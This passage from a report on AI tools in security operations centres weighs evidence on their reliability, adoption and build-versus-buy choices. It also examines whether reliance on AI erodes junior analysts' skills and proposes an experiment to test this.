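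Forum users found the tools both useful and unreliable. They expressed 54 positive and 10 negative opinions about efficiency, but 3 positive and 55 negative opinions about reliability. One experienced analyst said that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another user said that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a model as dealing with incidents. Forums attract people with strong opinions, so these experiences may not be typical.

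Chuvakin and Rochford also found limited use. Their report draws on more than 30 vendor briefings, interviews with people who run these tools, and public comments, some from Reddit, so it is not fully independent of Nath's evidence. They describe "pilot purgatory", in which a successful trial leads to a small deployment that gathers context and writes summaries but never takes on riskier work. Rochford adds that analysts may see AI summaries on every alert without trusting them. Adoption figures that count every analyst who sees a summary are therefore a poor measure of reliance.

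One Reddit comment in their report describes an informal test of a language model on 348 known false positives and one simulated attack. The model missed the attack and was right in 71% of cases, which means it raised about 100 false alarms. Labeling every case harmless would have been right 99.7% of the time. One attack is too few to estimate the model's recall, but the false alarms alone would have made it hard to use.

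The evidence is also mixed on whether SOCs should build AI tools or buy them. Several engineering teams told Chuvakin and Rochford that a general-purpose model with access to internal documents worked better than commercial products that lacked local context. Kohgadai reports that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools have since scrapped or replaced them. Prophet has an interest in that result because it sells an alternative to in-house tools. The two reports could both be accurate, since a tool can work well at first and still be too much trouble to maintain.

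Doubts about reliability have not stopped adoption. Many of Thurner's participants felt competition left them little choice, and one engineer said, "There's no turning back now." Executives may also be more optimistic than the people closer to the work. In Swimlane's April survey, they were three times as likely as managers to say AI was working as expected.

### Are junior analysts losing skills?

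Practitioners worry that analysts will forget how to work without AI, or that newcomers will never learn. An analyst in Thurner's study compared working without AI to map reading, and predicted that SOCs would raise a generation that could not function without language models. In Swimlane's survey, 24% said that AI had limited their ability to build skills. Of the answers to a question about careers, 37% were that entry-level jobs would have higher requirements, and 10% were that juniors would have fewer chances to gain experience.

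Nath and colleagues note that supervising a model requires experienced analysts, but people gain that experience through the entry-level work that models are taking over. Techitup Middle East's *SANS Finds Cyber Talent Shortage Misguided, Points to AI Skills Gap* reports a similar finding from a workforce study with almost 1,000 respondents. Some of Thurner's participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought that models help juniors most. If both groups are right, juniors benefit most from models but can't reliably spot their errors.

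There are a few concrete cases of jobs disappearing. A CISO at a large European company told Chuvakin and Rochford that an AI-driven service had automated phishing-triage roles within weeks. Someone on Reddit said their company had dismissed all eight of its Tier 1 analysts. But the loss of entry-level work began before language models. Conventional playbooks had already taken over nearly all of that team's work, and an AI tool took over only the remaining phishing reports.

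Analysts may also learn less from routine work than these arguments assume. Some people on Reddit described Tier 1 work as little more than clicking buttons. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2025 report by Abnormal AI in which 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were holding back their careers. An analyst probably learns very little from closing the hundredth identical false alarm, although she may learn what normal activity looks like from the first few.

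AI can also help people learn. The CISO with the training assistant said new employees became ready for work much faster, and Gillespie's analysts improved by checking an AI's investigations. An engineer was pleased that juniors now asked a model their questions, which left senior staff more time for other work. This may have a drawback, because a senior colleague who answers a question may notice that the junior has misunderstood something more basic.

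None of these sources measured anyone's skill. The best measurement mentioned so far, the 6% fall in clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided, comes from a different profession and concerns people who were already trained, so it is weak evidence about newcomers who have used AI from the start. Job satisfaction is not a good proxy for skill, since Swimlane found it almost the same among people who said AI was helping their skills and people who said the opposite. Any shortage of experienced analysts would take years to appear, because today's juniors would not yet be expected to lead major investigations.

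A SOC could test whether seeing the tool's verdict first affects how much its own analysts improve. It could have new analysts judge a set of old cases without AI when they start, and a similar set six months later. In between, half of them could investigate each alert before seeing the tool's verdict, while the other half see the verdict first. If the first group improved more, the SOC would have good reason to keep some unaided work in its training, even if that slowed junior analysts down.
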